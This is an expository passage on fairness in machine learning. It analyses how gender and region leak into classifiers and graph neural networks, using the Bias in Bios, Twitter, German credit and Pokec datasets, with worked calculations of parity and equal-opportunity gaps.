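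To measure how much gender information remained, they trained separate classifiers to guess gender from the scrubbed text. They drew 1,000 biographies of men and 1,000 of women from each of 21 occupations, so that knowing someone's occupation would not help predict gender. The bag-of-words model was right 65.5 percent of the time and the neural network 68.2 percent, against 50 percent for chance. These figures are lower than those for likes and film ratings, but they measure only how much the biographies of men and women in the same job differ. This difference can produce an equal opportunity gap. If the scrubbed biographies of male and female surgeons looked alike, any classifier would recognise the same share of each as surgeons.

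With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones. This pattern held across occupations. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifier did on its women relative to its men, with a correlation of 0.85. Scrubbing narrowed the gaps while accuracy stayed about the same, but very large gaps remained in some occupations, and the correlation fell only to 0.74. For the word vectors it fell from 0.86 to 0.71 and for the neural network from 0.82 to 0.74. (A correlation describes how regular the pattern is and not how large the gaps are, so these figures cannot show how much of the problem scrubbing solved.)

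Some of the gap in the full text came directly from the gendered words. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the remaining gendered words for those of the other gender, the predicted occupation changed for 5.5 percent of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2 percent with the word vectors and 4.6 percent with the neural network. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier recognised as rappers only after the swap, 14.7 percent had previously been assigned the occupation "model".

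After scrubbing, the neural network seems to give other words more weight. It assigns each word in a biography an attention weight, which is roughly the word's share in the prediction. The words most useful for guessing gender in scrubbed text were *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*. In every occupation, the occupation classifier gave *women* more weight when it was trained on scrubbed text than on unscrubbed text. The word can be relevant to a job, since a biography that mentions women's health may well belong to a physician, but removing pronouns would not make it more relevant. Part of the increase may occur because the weights in each biography add up to one, so deleting some words leaves more weight for the others.

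The scrubbed biographies used to train one network did not contain the word *she*. When the researchers gave that network unscrubbed biographies, it still put a great deal of weight on the word, more than the network trained with pronouns did. The vector for *she*, which came from earlier training on other web text, probably resembles those of other gendered words, so what the network had learned about *mother* or *women* carried over.

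### How a gap can compound

De-Arteaga and colleagues were especially concerned about what happens when employers recruit through such a classifier. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. Because the classifier missed more of them, they were only 11.6 percent of the surgeons it correctly identified. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of women in an occupation and $t_w$ and $t_m$ are the shares of women and men whom the classifier recognises, then

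$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{t_w}{t_m}$$

where $\pi'$ is the share of women among those it recognises. Whenever the smaller group also has the lower recognition rate, its share shrinks. The correlation found in the biographies means that this is what usually happens, to women in surgery and to men in occupations where most people are women.

If the people recognised in one round become the candidates for the next, the minority's share shrinks again. Applying the two rates for surgeons a second time would lower the share of women from 11.6 to 9.2 percent, and a third time would lower it to 7.2 percent. In the researchers' simulation of ten rounds, the gap also widened as the minority became smaller, following the trend across occupations.

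The simulation makes the strong assumptions that every candidate passes through the classifier each time and that nobody new enters. The theorem also covers only people whose occupation is correctly identified, but a recruiter who contacts everyone classified as a surgeon would also reach some people who are not surgeons. So the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the effect a compounding of injustice, a term from political philosophy, only when the original imbalance was unjust.

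### Newer text models and labels known to be biased

Newer text models have not made scrubbing more effective. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested nine ways of turning biographies into numbers, from older word vectors to OpenAI models, on 24,000 synthetic CVs. A classifier guessed gender correctly at least 97 percent of the time from the original biographies and 75 to 80 percent of the time from the scrubbed ones.

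That is higher than the 68 percent from 2019, but better models explain only a little of the difference. Averaged fastText vectors, an older method that De-Arteaga and colleagues also used, already reached 74.5 percent on the new data, and the best OpenAI model reached 80.2. The rest must come mainly from the data and the set-up. For example, the synthetic CVs have equal numbers of men and women in each broad sector, but men and women can still hold different jobs within a sector.

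Because these CVs are synthetic, the dataset can include two suitability scores for each candidate, one without gender bias and one deliberately biased. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained their models on the biased score, as a firm with a biased hiring history would have to, and checked how many of the 100 truly best candidates appeared in each model's top 100. The published rates imply that 49 of these truly best candidates were men and 51 were women.

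| | Original biographies | Scrubbed biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Best men found | 90–98% | 78–86% |
| Best women found | 35–47% | 61–71% |
| Gap between them | 49–63 points | 9–21 points |

The ranges cover the nine text models. Scrubbing removed most of the gap, so crude deletion can be worthwhile even if it leaves gender easy to guess. Scrubbing doesn't explain the whole reduction, because the researchers also favoured settings that gave men and women similar scores, under somewhat different limits for the two kinds of text. A single person also changes these rates by two points. Even after scrubbing, every model missed more of the best women than of the best men. An evaluation against the biased scores would have counted much of this disparity as accuracy.

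### Psychologists and computer scientists on Twitter

None of these studies of text used connections between people. Qian and colleagues found that edges barely help prediction on several older datasets, and they built a new dataset from Twitter in which edges do help. They started with randomly chosen users, added those users' followers, and repeated this until they had six layers. The Occupation dataset has 6,951 users who work in psychology or computer science, and 44,166 edges showing who follows whom. The task is to predict a user's field, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

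Each user's features are 768 numbers, which the researchers produced by converting the user's tweets into numbers with BERT, a language model, and averaging the results. Gender is not among the features, but tweets reveal it quite well. In *Gender prediction using limited Twitter Data* (2020), a Dutch version of BERT predicted gender with an F1 score of nearly 83 percent from 200 tweets per person and 70 percent from 20.

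The two fields have very different proportions of men and women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 1,751 | 2,951 |
| Computer science | 1,699 | 550 |
| Share in computer science | 49.2% | 15.7% |

The label gap is therefore 33.5 points, almost the same as in the hobby example. These shares describe a chain of Twitter followers and say little about the two professions as a whole. Qian and colleagues trained an MLP and a GCN on these data, with the following average results over five runs:

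| | MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| F1 for computer science | 61.9% | 70.0% |
| ΔSP | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| ΔEO | 13.1 | 16.0 |

The models' predictions depend on more than gender. Fewer than half of the men are in computer science, so the best guess from gender alone is always "psychology", which is right for 67.6 percent of users. Both models are well above that accuracy, so the tweets must contain information about the field beyond what they reveal about gender. ΔEO is also well below ΔSP, whereas the two would be equal if the tweets were only a proxy for gender. But ΔEO is far from zero, so the tweets of men and women in the same field must differ in ways that affect the predictions.

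The edges improve accuracy because 95 percent of them join two people in the same field. *Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language Information* (2018) also found that, with most of its models, whom people follow on Twitter predicts their occupation better than the topics they write about. In the Occupation dataset, 62 percent of edges join two people of the same gender (sensitive homophily), compared with about 50 percent if users had connected at random. Much of that difference may arise because people mostly connect within their own field. If they did so at random, the share would be 63 percent in computer science and 53 percent in psychology.

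### Why the predicted gap is smaller than the real one

Both models predict a smaller difference between men and women than the labels contain, 21 and 25 points compared with 33.5. Mistakes alone can shrink ΔSP below the label gap, as in the earlier example of the two regions, so the smaller difference doesn't show that the models reduce the imbalance. The fair comparison is with a model that makes as many mistakes but at the same rate for men and women.

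The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many men and women each model correctly and incorrectly assigned to computer science. Accuracy and F1 together give the totals, and the two gender gaps give the split between men and women. This assumes that the test users have the same make-up as the whole dataset and that men had the higher rates.

| Share predicted to be in computer science (estimates) | MLP | GCN |
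|---|---|---|
| Men in computer science | 57% | 70% |
| Women in computer science | 44% | 54% |
| Men in psychology | 13% | 14% |
| Women in psychology | 7% | 9% |

Overall, the MLP correctly identifies about 54 percent of the computer scientists and mislabels about 10 percent of the psychologists as computer scientists. If those rates were the same for both genders, ΔSP would be about 15 points. It is 21.4, so unequal error rates add between 6 and 7 points. For the GCN, equal rates would give about 18.5 points, and unequal rates again add between 6 and 7. On this estimate, almost all of the rise in ΔSP from the MLP to the GCN comes from better prediction of a real difference in occupation between the genders.

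The rise in ΔEO can't be explained in the same way, because a perfect model would have a ΔEO of zero. The rise is also less certain, because it is 3 points, while ΔEO varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.6 points for the MLP and 1.8 for the GCN.

A small ΔSP can be a sign that a model has learned very little. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, built a network from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and trained models to predict who is a politician. Of the people with a known gender and label, 77 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women were politicians, a label gap of 56 points. A GCN had a ΔSP of 2.0 and a ΔEO of 0.8. But its accuracy was 67.1 percent, and labeling everyone a politician would have been about 66.8 percent accurate, so the GCN probably labeled nearly everyone a politician.

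Another model in Sasaki's benchmark reached an accuracy of 73 percent, with a ΔSP of 21 and a ΔEO of 14. Labeling every man a politician and every woman a non-politician would have been correct for 77 percent of people, so a model can become much more accurate on this task by finding proxies for gender.

### Accurate prediction or unfair treatment

The objection that statistical parity rules out a perfect predictor also applies to the Twitter gap, because men in the dataset are three times as likely as women to be in computer science. The objection is largely right about ΔSP.

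A simulation by Lipton and colleagues shows how forcing this gap to zero can itself be unfair. The simulated employers had hired only on work experience, and men had more of it on average. A model trained on those decisions used only experience and hired more men. The researchers then trained a model to hire men and women at nearly equal rates without using gender at prediction time. It did so by favouring long hair, which was irrelevant to the job but more common among women. Some short-haired women lost jobs that the first model would have given them, while some long-haired men gained jobs.

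However, the objection does not explain ΔEO. By the estimates above, the MLP misses 56 percent of the women in computer science and 43 percent of the men. Failing to recognise these women is an error, however rare they are in the data. Their rarity alone cannot produce the gap, because a model without access to gender treats two people with the same features alike. It can miss a larger share of the women only if women in computer science have different features from men in the field.

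De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that men and women may specialise in different areas of the same occupation, which could explain those differences. A computer scientist who studies how people use software, for example, might tweet a good deal about psychology. If more women than men work in that area, a model would miss more women even if it made no use of gender as such. Comparing men and women within each specialism would test this, but the dataset records only two broad fields. Even if this explanation is right, the women the model misses could still miss job adverts.

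Accuracy is an even weaker defence of a gender gap when a model is mostly wrong. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) had 16 small open language models choose occupations for 30,000 of the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with no training on the task. It measured the gap as the share of one gender's predictions that would have to change for both genders to have the same mix of predicted occupations. The smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, was right only 13.9 percent of the time but had a gap of 24.3 points, which can hardly be a by-product of accurate prediction. A larger version was right 28.7 percent of the time and had a gap of 13.3 points.

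On the Twitter data, the GCN is more accurate than the MLP but treats women and men less equally. If the estimates are right, replacing the MLP with the GCN would raise the share of female computer scientists who get a relevant job advert from 44 to 54 percent, and the share of male ones from 57 to 70 percent. The gap between women and men would grow from 13 to 16 percentage points.

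## German credit data: removing gender and the features correlated with it

The models in the Twitter study never had gender as an input, so the results do not show how much it would help to delete gender together with the features most closely related to it. Wang and colleagues tried this on German credit data, bank records that other researchers had converted into a graph. Deleting four of the 27 features reduced a GCN's ΔSP from 35 points to 11 or 8, depending on how they chose the four. The drop from 35 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 11 and 8 is much less certain, as is their explanation that propagation changes which features reveal gender.

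### A thousand loans from the 1970s

The data cover 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The 700 who kept up their payments are labeled good credit, and the 300 who did not are labeled bad credit. The bank's real default rate was lower. Fabris and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that the sample overrepresents bad loans and excludes applicants the bank refused. The data are still popular. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), which also uses them, cites the survey's finding that 35 fairness papers had used them, the third-highest count among 200 datasets.

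The gender column lists 690 clients as men and 310 as women. According to counts published by Qian and colleagues, 72.3 percent of the men and 64.8 percent of the women had good credit. The label gap is 7.5 points, compared with 33.5 in the Twitter data.

The gender column is wrong for some clients. The original records combine sex and marital status in a single code, and the original documentation assigned each value to one sex. The corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), states that single men and non-single women share a value, so nobody can recover the sex of clients with that value. The "women" in these experiments therefore include single men. Fabris and colleagues call results that rely on this column "noisy at best".

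The graph version also has a separate "single" column, which must come from the same code. *One Fits All* (2024) reports that a plain GCN had a ΔSP of 36.3 points by gender, 34.1 by the "single" column and 20.2 by age. So "gender" below means recorded gender, a mixture of sex and marital status. The data can still show how a model uses a recorded trait and its proxies, but they are poor evidence of how a bank's model would treat actual women.

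### Edges made from similar features

Nothing in the bank's records shows who knew whom. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, created the edges by comparing the clients' features. For each pair of clients they calculated a Minkowski distance $d$ (a family of measures that includes ordinary straight-line distance) and turned it into a similarity:

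$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

They then drew an edge between two clients if their similarity reached 80 percent of the highest similarity. Suppose the most similar pair is at a distance of 1. Its similarity is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.4, and any two clients at a distance of 1.5 or less get an edge. The rule produced 22,242 edges, or about 44 per client.

Agarwal and colleagues built a second network, Credit, from 30,000 credit card users with 13 features each, using the same method. The task is to predict who will default on the next payment, and the sensitive attribute is whether a user is over 25. With a threshold of 70 percent, the network has 1.4 million edges, and the average user has about 96.

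An edge in either network means only that two people have similar records, and that similarity depends on how the records express each feature. For example, according to the corrected release of the data, the loan amounts went through an unknown transformation before publication. The original amounts would have given different distances and probably different edges.

Qian and colleagues object that edges of this kind repeat what the features already contain, and so add no useful information for prediction. The make-up of the German network supports them. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives the share of edges that join two clients with the same credit label as 0.59, and Wang and colleagues give the sensitive homophily as 0.80. The group sizes determine what to expect if edges had nothing to do with either:

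| Share of edges joining two clients with | Expected by chance | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| the same credit label | 58% | 59% |
| the same recorded gender | 57% | 80% |

A client's neighbours therefore help a good deal in predicting the client's recorded gender, but their credit labels barely help in predicting the client's own. This may be partly because gender was one of the features used to compare clients. If so, the edges still contain some information about gender after the gender column is deleted.

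### Masking four features

Wang and colleagues began by measuring how closely each feature follows gender, using the Pearson correlation:

$$\rho_i = \frac{E[(x_i-\mu_i)(s-\mu_s)]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_s}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $s$ is gender coded as 0 or 1, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are averages and standard deviations. The result is 0 if the two groups have the same average and 1 or −1 if the feature determines gender exactly.

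They then masked one feature at a time and trained an MLP and a GCN on the rest. Both models had a single layer and no ReLU, so they could only add up weighted features. Masking gender alone did not eliminate the gap, which shows that other features revealed gender. Masking one of the other features they tried almost always lowered the gap too, and tended to lower it more when the feature was more strongly correlated with gender.

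In the main experiment, the researchers masked four features at once. They chose the four most strongly correlated with gender, first in the original data and then after propagation. Both sets included gender itself. They also tested a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the neighbours' features instead of averaging them and then passes the sum through a small neural network.

| | No masking | Top four before propagation | Top four after propagation |
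|---|---|---|---|
| GCN: ΔSP | 35.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| GCN: AUC | 74.1 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| MLP: ΔSP | 29.3 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| MLP: AUC | 72.0 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| GIN: ΔSP | 13.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| GIN: AUC | 72.7 | 71.7 | 70.8 |

Masking cut ΔSP by more than two thirds in every model and lowered AUC by 0.3 to 2.1 points. For the GCN, ΔEO fell from 25.2 to 9.6 and 6.9.

Wang and colleagues also conclude from the higher gap of the GCN that the graph structure adds bias of its own. The table gives only weak support for this. The GCN's gap is 6 points larger than the MLP's, but it varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and the GIN uses the same edges and has less than half the MLP's gap. (Qian and colleagues later found a much larger difference between the GCN and the MLP, because their MLP had a much smaller gap.)

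### How much of the drop comes from proxies

The experiment compares unmasked models, which had gender as an input, with models that lacked both gender and three other features. The table has no column for masking gender alone, so readers cannot separate the effect of the proxies from that of gender.

Gender itself probably accounts for a good part of the drop. When Agarwal and colleagues switched the recorded gender in the German data and nothing else, 21 percent of a GCN's predictions changed. Only 8 percent of a GIN's did, which fits with its smaller gap. If a model relies on the gender column as heavily as the GCN does, removing the column will make its predictions for men and women more alike, even if all the proxies remain.

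A second complication is that most clients get a positive prediction. A model that predicted good credit for everyone would be right 70 percent of the time and have an F1 score of 82.4 and a ΔSP of zero. In the masking experiment, all nine F1 scores on the German data lie between 81.4 and 83.5, so we can't tell from them whether a model has become fairer or now approves nearly everybody. AUC doesn't help much either, because it measures how well a model ranks clients, not where it sets the cutoff for a positive prediction.

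The unmasked GCN's published accuracy of 73.4 percent suggests that it predicted good credit for roughly 92 percent of men and 57 percent of women, assuming that the test clients resemble the whole dataset and that the model approved men more often. If its error rates had been the same for both genders, the 7.5-point gap between men and women in the labels would have produced a ΔSP of only about 2 points. Almost all of the 35-point difference therefore comes from the model's error rates differing by gender.

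If the masked GCN approved 95 percent of clients, ΔSP could not exceed 16 points. Even if every refused client were a woman, only 16 percent of the women would be refused. A high approval rate could therefore explain part of the fall in ΔSP from 35 to 11 points. Comparing the models at the same approval rate would rule this out.

### How averaging can make a feature revealing

The two rankings differ because a feature's correlation with gender can change when a GCN averages it over neighbours. In the German data, the seventh feature was almost unrelated to gender at first but became highly correlated after propagation. This can happen, for example, in a graph of three men and three women where one man and one woman have the feature (value 1). The man with the feature is linked to both other men. The woman with it has no links, and the other two women are linked to each other.

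| Person | Neighbours | Value | Average, including own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man A | B and C | 1 | 1/3 |
| Man B | A | 0 | 1/2 |
| Man C | A | 0 | 1/2 |
| Woman D | none | 1 | 1 |
| Woman E | F | 0 | 0 |
| Woman F | E | 0 | 0 |

Before averaging, a third of each group has the feature, so its correlation with gender is zero. Afterwards the mean is 0.44 for men and 0.33 for women, and the correlation is about 0.16. (With the published GCN's extra scaling for well-connected neighbours, it is 0.07.)

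Nobody's features have changed. What matters is that A's value enters three averages and D's only one. In general, the weight of person $j$'s value in the total of all the averages is

$$c_j = \sum_{i \in N(j)\cup\{j\}} \frac{1}{d_i+1}$$

where $N(j)$ is the set of $j$'s neighbours and $d_i$ is the number of neighbours that person $i$ has. For A this is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3, and for D it is 1. In a network built from similarity, a feature could become a proxy for gender in this way if the men who have it resemble many other clients and the women who have it are unusual.

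Averaging can also amplify an existing correlation. In the earlier network where seven of each person's eight friends came from the same group, it would raise a correlation from 0.1 to 0.23.

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about propagation that does not cover the mechanism in the example. They assume that the people in each average are typical members of their groups, and that a share $\chi$ of them come from the person's own group. Averaging then multiplies the difference between the group means by $2\chi-1$, which is 0.61 for the German network. The factor is the same for every feature, so a feature with no difference between men and women would still have none after propagation. For the seventh feature to change as it did, the neighbours must have been untypical in some way. This is to be expected, because the edges join people because they are alike.

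### Does the new ranking explain the smaller gap?

For the GCN, masking features by their ranking after propagation gave a ΔSP 3.1 points lower than masking them by their original ranking. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the change in correlations after propagation, since a GCN works with averaged features.

The MLP's results are a problem for this explanation. The MLP does no averaging, so only the correlations in the original data matter to it. Yet using the ranking after propagation also reduced its gap from 8.3 to 6.6 and slightly raised its AUC. Whatever made the second set of four features a better choice for the MLP may also have made it a better choice for the GCN.

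Averaging a feature over similar clients may act as a crude prediction of that feature from the rest of a client's profile. If a certain kind of profile is more common among men, a feature typical of that profile would rank higher after averaging, even if its own correlation with gender is weak. Removing it could then help any model, whether or not it uses edges. Nobody seems to have tested this on the German data.

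The difference could also be due to chance. The masking results have no error bars, but if the masked GCNs varied between runs as much as the unmasked one, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of 4.6 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 3.1 points. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also warn on the study's code page, *FairVGNN*, that one version of their propagation step gives different results each time it runs.

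Very small gaps are hard to interpret because ΔSP is an absolute value, so chance differences between men and women don't cancel out when averaged. If a quarter of the clients served as the test set, it would contain about 78 women and 172 men. A model that approved 85 percent of clients regardless of gender would have an average ΔSP of about 4 points. The GIN's drop in ΔSP from 3.0 to 1.5 therefore means little, and its ΔEO rose from 1.7 to 2.7.

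### Why masking barely helped on Credit

On the Credit network, masking four of the 13 features had very little effect on the gap between the two age groups:

| | ΔSP, no masking | ΔSP, top four before propagation | ΔSP, top four after propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 12.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| MLP | 11.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| GIN | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.0 |

AUC fell by about a point in each model, roughly as much as in the German data, but fairness barely improved. The two rankings gave identical results for the GCN and the MLP because the correlations with age changed little during propagation.

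Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlations were stable in Credit because its sensitive homophily is higher, 0.96 compared with 0.80 in the German network. But about 91 percent of Credit users belong to one age group, so the figure would be 0.84 even if edges were unrelated to age. The edge counts from Qian and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. In the German network, 86 percent of men's links and 66 percent of women's go to their own group. In Credit, the figures are 98 percent for the larger age group and 58 percent for the smaller. If neighbours were typical members of their groups, averaging over them would shrink the difference between the group means to a little over half its original size in both networks. The correlation also changed in the six-person example, where homophily is exactly 1. Something else about the features or the edges must explain why Credit was more stable.

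Stable correlations would in any case explain only why the two rankings agree, and not why masking did so little. One likely reason is that correlation with the sensitive attribute is only half of what makes a feature matter. If a model's score is a weighted sum of features, the difference between the average scores of two groups is

$$\text{gap in mean scores} = \sum_i w_i\,(\mu_{i,0}-\mu_{i,1})$$

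where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and the bracket is the difference between the groups' averages for it. Suppose one feature differs by half a standard deviation between the groups and has a weight of 0.1, while another differs by only a fifth but has a weight of 1. The first adds 0.05 to the gap and the second 0.2. A ranking by correlation would mask the first and leave the second. On Credit, the heavily weighted features could well be those about past payments, which are obviously relevant to default.

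The sensitive attribute also affected the GCN's predictions less on Credit than on German. When Agarwal and colleagues switched the age group, only 2 percent of the GCN's predictions changed, compared with 21 percent when they switched gender in the German data, so there was less to gain from deleting the column. This does not explain the GIN's result, because about 15 percent of its predictions changed but masking still lowered its gap by only half a point.

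Wang and colleagues then built a method that learns during training which features to mask, so the choice no longer depends on correlation alone. However, *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* reports that training is often unstable with such methods.

### What a correlation ranking misses

Ranking features individually also doesn't show how well they predict gender together. As with Facebook Likes, many weak proxies can jointly reveal it even if none of them seems worth masking.

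Some combinations of features reveal gender even when no single feature correlates with it. For example, half the men could rent their home and have a telephone while the other half do neither, and half the women could only rent while the other half only have a telephone. Half of each group would then rent and half would have a telephone, so neither feature would correlate with gender, but the two together would determine it. The one-layer MLP and GCN could not use this pattern because they only add features up. A GIN could, since it contains a nonlinear network. Training a second, nonlinear model to predict gender from the remaining features could reveal both kinds of leakage.

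## Region and gender on the Pokec friendship network

The edges of Pokec, a Slovak social network, are friendships that users declared themselves, whereas edges in the German credit data only linked clients with similar records. When Dai and Wang gave a model these friendships to help predict people's field of work, the gap between regions grew to 2.5 to 3 times its previous size. Gender behaves differently, because one round of averaging over friends hides most of what a user's profile reveals about it, although the friends of those friends reveal it quite well.

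### The users and the task

SNAP's official dataset page, *soc pokec*, describes Pokec as the most popular online social network in Slovakia. The dataset covers the whole network, with 1,632,803 anonymized users and 30,622,564 friendships, or about 19 per user. Friendships have a direction, so one user can list another without appearing on the other's list. The profiles are in Slovak and contain gender, age, hobbies, interests and education. Some users also state their field of work.

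Dai and Wang took two smaller networks, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, from the 2012 data for an experiment first posted in 2020. Each network consists of users from the two major regions of one province.

| | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 67,797 | 66,569 |
| Friendships | 882,765 | 729,129 |
| Size of the larger region relative to the smaller | 1.84 | 2.46 |
| Friendships within one region | 95.5% | 95.7% |
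| The same, if users made friends at random | 54% | 59% |

The models learned from 500 labeled users to predict which of two classes a user's field of work belonged to. Every user had 59 profile features, and region was the sensitive attribute. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023), which reused both networks, states that the sensitive attribute is not among the features. Gender is an ordinary profile field in this task, so a model may use it directly. Measuring a gender gap on these networks with gender still in the profile therefore does not isolate the effect of proxies.

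Results from different papers on Pokec-z and Pokec-n are not always comparable. Researchers have sampled the two networks differently, according to the survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023). Jiang and colleagues' version, for example, has 276 features for Pokec-z and 265 for Pokec-n, instead of 59.

### The gap with and without friendships

Dai and Wang compared an MLP with a GCN. They also trained an MLP on the profile features plus a description of each user's position in the network. An older method called DeepWalk produces this description by taking random walks from friend to friend. Users who turn up on the same walks get similar numbers. The results are averages over five runs:

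| | MLP | MLP with network position | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z: accuracy | 65.3% | 68.6% | 70.2% |
| Pokec-z: ΔSP | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Pokec-z: ΔEO | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-n: accuracy | 63.1% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Pokec-n: ΔSP | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Pokec-n: ΔEO | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.8 |

The GCN is 5 to 7 points more accurate than the MLP, and all its gaps are larger. ΔSP rises by about 6 points in both networks. In the German data a rise of that size could have been chance, because the runs differed so much from one another. Here ΔSP varied between runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so chance differences in training are a poor explanation. (Later reruns on the same networks found much smaller gaps, for reasons that have more to do with the set-up than with chance.)

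ΔEO would matter most to an advertiser looking for people in the positive class, because it measures how much the share of these people the advertiser finds differs between the regions. On Pokec-z, the difference is 2 percentage points with the MLP and 9 with the GCN.

On Twitter, most of the rise in ΔSP seemed to come from better prediction of a real difference between the groups, so it is worth checking whether the same is true here. Dai and Wang's dataset statistics do not include the label gap between regions, but a rough calculation is possible without it. If the two classes are about equally common and a model makes mistakes at the same rates in both regions, then

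$$\Delta_{SP} = (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1) \times \text{label gap}$$

If the MLP's whole gap on Pokec-z came from the labels in this way, the label gap would be 3.8 / 0.306, or about 12 points, and a GCN with 70.2 percent accuracy would have a ΔSP of 5.0. Its actual ΔSP is 9.9. The same calculation for Pokec-n gives 5.2, and the actual figure is 9.6. Better prediction can therefore account for only about 20 percent of the rise in ΔSP from the MLP to the GCN on Pokec-z and 30 percent on Pokec-n. ΔEO supports this conclusion. Unequal labels alone would leave it at zero, but the GCN's ΔEO is about as large as its ΔSP or larger.

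The middle column of the table shows that friendships can widen the gap even if the model never averages over them. Because 95 percent of friendships are between users in the same region, a random walk rarely leaves its starting region, and a user's position in the network must reveal their region very well. Adding this position to the MLP produced about half of the rise in ΔSP on Pokec-z and most of it on Pokec-n. The GCN's further increase could come from stronger proxies in the averaged profiles or from its higher accuracy.

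Dai and Wang also tried a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each friend instead of treating all friends alike. Its ΔSP was 9.1 on Pokec-z and 9.4 on Pokec-n, hardly different from the GCN's. If nearly all of a user's friends live in the same region, no choice of weights will bring in much information from the other region. Dai and Wang's remedy was FairGNN, a model they trained to keep a second network from predicting users' region.

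### Mixing and denoising

Averaging pulls the two groups closer together, as in the earlier example with eight friends each. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls this effect mixing. Averaging also reduces random variation within each group, which the paper calls denoising.

That paper is about accuracy, so its groups are the classes a model has to predict, and it describes denoising as the desirable effect. For leakage, if the groups are regions, denoising is harmful because it makes the regions easier to tell apart, and mixing protects users. A GCN does both to every feature at once, whether the feature is relevant to the task or only a proxy for region.

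The paper also shows that all nodes' features converge as a model adds layers of averaging, and that in dense random networks this takes surprisingly few layers. Leakage through averaged features therefore does not keep growing with every layer.

### When averaging strengthens a proxy

Jiang and colleagues worked out which effect wins after a single round. Their theorem is about random networks described by four numbers: the number of users $n$, the share $c$ who belong to group A, the density $\rho$ (the chance that two random users are friends) and the sensitive homophily $\epsilon$. These determine the chance $p$ that two members of the same group are friends and the chance $q$ that two members of different groups are:

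$$p = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon}{c^2+(1-c)^2}, \qquad q = \frac{\rho\,(1-\epsilon)}{2c(1-c)}$$

The theorem assumes that features follow bell curves, with different averages in the two groups but the same spread and correlations. It also assumes that friendships form independently of one another, with a probability that depends only on the two people's groups. Under this assumption, two people in the same region are no more likely to be friends if both play the guitar.

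Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the sizes of the groups. The average for a member of A then covers this many people, counting the member:

$$m_A = (n_A-1)\,p + 1 + n_B\,q$$

and $m_B$ is the same with A and B exchanged. A share $a_A$ of the people in that average belong to group A, while in the average for a member of B the share is only $a_B$:

$$a_A = \frac{(n_A-1)\,p+1}{m_A}, \qquad a_B = \frac{n_A\,q}{m_B}$$

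After averaging, the distance between the group means is $a_A - a_B$ times what it was, which is the mixing. The variance within each group falls to $1/m_A$ or $1/m_B$ of its old value, which is the denoising. Jiang and colleagues prove that leakage increases if

$$(a_A-a_B)^2 \, \min(m_A, m_B) > 1$$

Their version of Pokec-z has about 18 neighbours per user, and that of Pokec-n about 15.5, if their edge counts include each friendship twice, once from each side. With these averages, a sensitive homophily of 95 percent and the region sizes given above, the left side is about 10 for Pokec-z and 7 for Pokec-n, so both networks are far from the borderline.

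The "leakage" in the theorem is an upper bound on the mutual information between group and features, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The theorem proves that this bound rises, but the mutual information may not rise with it. With two groups of equal size, the mutual information does rise, because the groups move further apart relative to their spread. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so leakage may also increase in groups of unequal size that fail it.

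Larger networks meet this condition more easily only because Jiang and colleagues hold the density fixed, which means that doubling the number of users also doubles each user's number of friends. In a real social network, people don't gain friends just because more users join. If the number of friends per person stays the same, the size of the network has almost no effect on whether the condition is met.

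### The balanced case in numbers

Suppose the two groups are the same size and every user has $d$ friends, a share $h$ of them from the user's own group. Suppose also that a feature has mean $\mu_A$ in one group and $\mu_B$ in the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both.

The average for a member of A covers $hd+1$ people from A, including the user, and $(1-h)d$ people from B. For a member of B it is the other way round. The difference between the two new group means is therefore

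$$\frac{(hd+1)-(1-h)d}{d+1}\,(\mu_A-\mu_B) = \frac{d(2h-1)+1}{d+1}\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

An average of $d+1$ independent values has variance $\sigma^2/(d+1)$. The separation between the groups is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. Squaring the first factor and dividing by the shrinkage in variance shows that averaging multiplies the squared separation by

$$\frac{\big(d(2h-1)+1\big)^2}{d+1}$$

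With $d = 16$ and $h = 0.95$ for region on Pokec, the numerator is 15.4², or 237, and dividing by 17 gives 13.95. The separation grows by a factor of 3.7, the square root of 13.95.

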